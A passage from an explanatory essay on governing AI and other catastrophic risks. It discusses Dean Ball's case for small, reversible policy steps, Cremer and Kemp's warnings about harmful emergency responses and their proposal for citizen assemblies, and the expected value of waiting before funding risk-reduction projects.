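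One proposal from the AI Futures Project would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest of these estimates. The example suggests that negotiators should work on cheap monitoring before they argue about the length of the pause. Its payoffs are invented, so it doesn't prove the proposal would fail.

### Steps that people can take back

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, prefers to start with much smaller steps. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he told Wiblin in an interview recorded in September 2025 that most proposals for governing it were premature.

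Ball mainly worries that early rules tend to last. Legislators might write rules against rogue AI when the greater danger is a company that has grown too powerful, and those rules might cripple the open models that could have kept that company's power in check. They might also base the rules on the computing power used to train a model, a measure that may soon be of little use. Ball would instead base them on a company's research spending, which companies already track for tax purposes. He also expects interest groups to capture any new regulator and use it to protect their jobs.

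He therefore looks for steps that would be worth taking in almost any future, such as requiring AI companies to publish how they handle serious risks and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. He also supports defences against well-understood threats, like screening DNA orders. Some of these measures have immediate benefits. For example, a company that can detect a user planning a biological attack can use similar methods to notice a suicidal teenager.

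Ball is willing to support action before he is certain. He opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models impressed him. This is a good example of changing one's mind as evidence comes in, but that approach works only if the evidence arrives before the disaster. Ball's view that democratic governments should mostly react to problems is also poorly suited to one that might allow no second attempt. He does accept that governments are better placed than markets to deal with unlikely catastrophes.

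Even transparency rules can have perverse effects. Wiblin's interview includes an example from Ball's time in government. American law lets the public request official records, which might include an official's conversations with a chatbot. Young staff avoid this by using AI on their personal accounts, where nobody can see it. Requiring AI companies to publish their safety tests could similarly encourage them to run fewer tests or avoid writing down the results. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying which tests a company has to run.

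No step is robust on every imaginable view of the future, and DiGiovanni would say that we can't even tell which steps come close. A more practical standard is whether somebody would notice the harm and could then stop it. A reporting rule does fairly well, since companies will complain about it and legislators can repeal it. Publishing the genome of a dangerous virus does very badly. A pause in AI development falls in between, because governments can lift it at any time but can't get rid of the chips that pile up in the meantime.

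Research into which steps help can also justify its expense. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out only very low research productivity has to choose the policy that deprives customers of 13% of five years' services. If better measurements showed that productivity was at least as high as the model assumes, the regulator could keep the same promises with a policy that deprives them of 4.1%. These measurements would be useful under either of Karnofsky's frames, since both sides need to know how quickly alignment research makes systems safer.

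### When the response does the damage

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that people who study existential risk pay too little attention to "response risk", the danger that a response to a threat will itself do harm. Climate scientists already include it in their assessments. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but if a war stopped the spraying, the warming it had been hiding would arrive quickly.

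Cremer and Kemp worry most about what frightened governments do. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its powers broadly underpin today's surveillance programmes. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex". They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. The study's measure of severity may have missed some of what made those disasters so deadly, which weakens this evidence.

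Extinction would be a better excuse for such powers than any threat so far. Nick Bostrom has discussed what people might need to do if weapons that could destroy civilisation became easy to make. He described a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for anyone building such a weapon. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring dictator would adopt the idea without waiting for these weapons to become easy to make, and they doubt that surveillance on this scale would work. They would rather ban the dangerous technology. As evidence that bans can work, they cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research. But weather weapons were easier to give up because they were never as valuable as AI.

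Cremer and Kemp propose letting more people decide. Specialists would put their recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would discuss and then approve or reject them. The field would also recruit people with a wider range of backgrounds and values. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that could kill them.

The calculations about the unilateralist's curse support the first argument. A majority vote works well when people make different mistakes, but a group of philosophers with similar educations may well make the same ones. The second argument is weaker, since elected legislators passed the Patriot Act. Cremer and Kemp would say that citizens who had months to deliberate would have chosen differently. Perhaps they would, but an emergency may not allow months of deliberation.

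Openness would be a bigger problem in biology than in AI policy, where citizens can usually discuss a pause or a surveillance law without learning how to build anything. In biology, an assembly can't judge whether to suppress a dangerous finding without hearing what it is, and the more people hear it, the more likely it is to leak. A small group with security clearance could decide such cases, but it would lack much of the diversity that was supposed to improve the decision.

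Public caution can also go wrong. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are far too risk-averse about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Rejecting a nuclear plant is also a choice, even if it feels to voters like leaving things alone. If their country burns coal instead, air pollution will kill people who might have lived.

### What happens if nobody acts

Doubt about whether a project would raise or lower a risk is not a reason to do nothing, because a funder with that doubt also can't say whether turning the project down would raise or lower the risk.

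The situation can also get worse whatever the funder decides, because companies will keep developing AI and new viruses will keep infecting people. Stopping all technological progress isn't automatically safe either. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster development can lower the total risk if stopping is dangerous, as it would be in a world that kept its nuclear weapons and never developed a defence against them.

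Natural disasters are no reason to rush a dangerous technology in the next decade. Cremer and Kemp report that the best estimates put the natural risk of extinction at no more than about 0.05% a century. At that rate, humanity would last about 200,000 years on average. Toby Ord has warned that giving up further technological progress would ensure our destruction by natural risks, but Cremer and Kemp think we could probably develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without developing everything else.

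There are still good reasons to hesitate before acting. A project costs money that could do good elsewhere, and many people think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. Waiting also leaves time to learn. For example, a project might have a 60% chance of cutting a risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Going ahead now would cut the risk by 0.02 points on average. If a year's research would reveal which effect the project has, the funder could wait and pay for it only if it helps, which would cut the risk by 0.06 points on average.

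But by then it may be too late to start. Waiting is better only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the project will still be possible and just as useful in a year. If the research wouldn't reveal anything, waiting has no such advantage, and the funder may lose the 0.02 points. Someone who wants to wait should be able to say what they expect to find out and how they would act on it.
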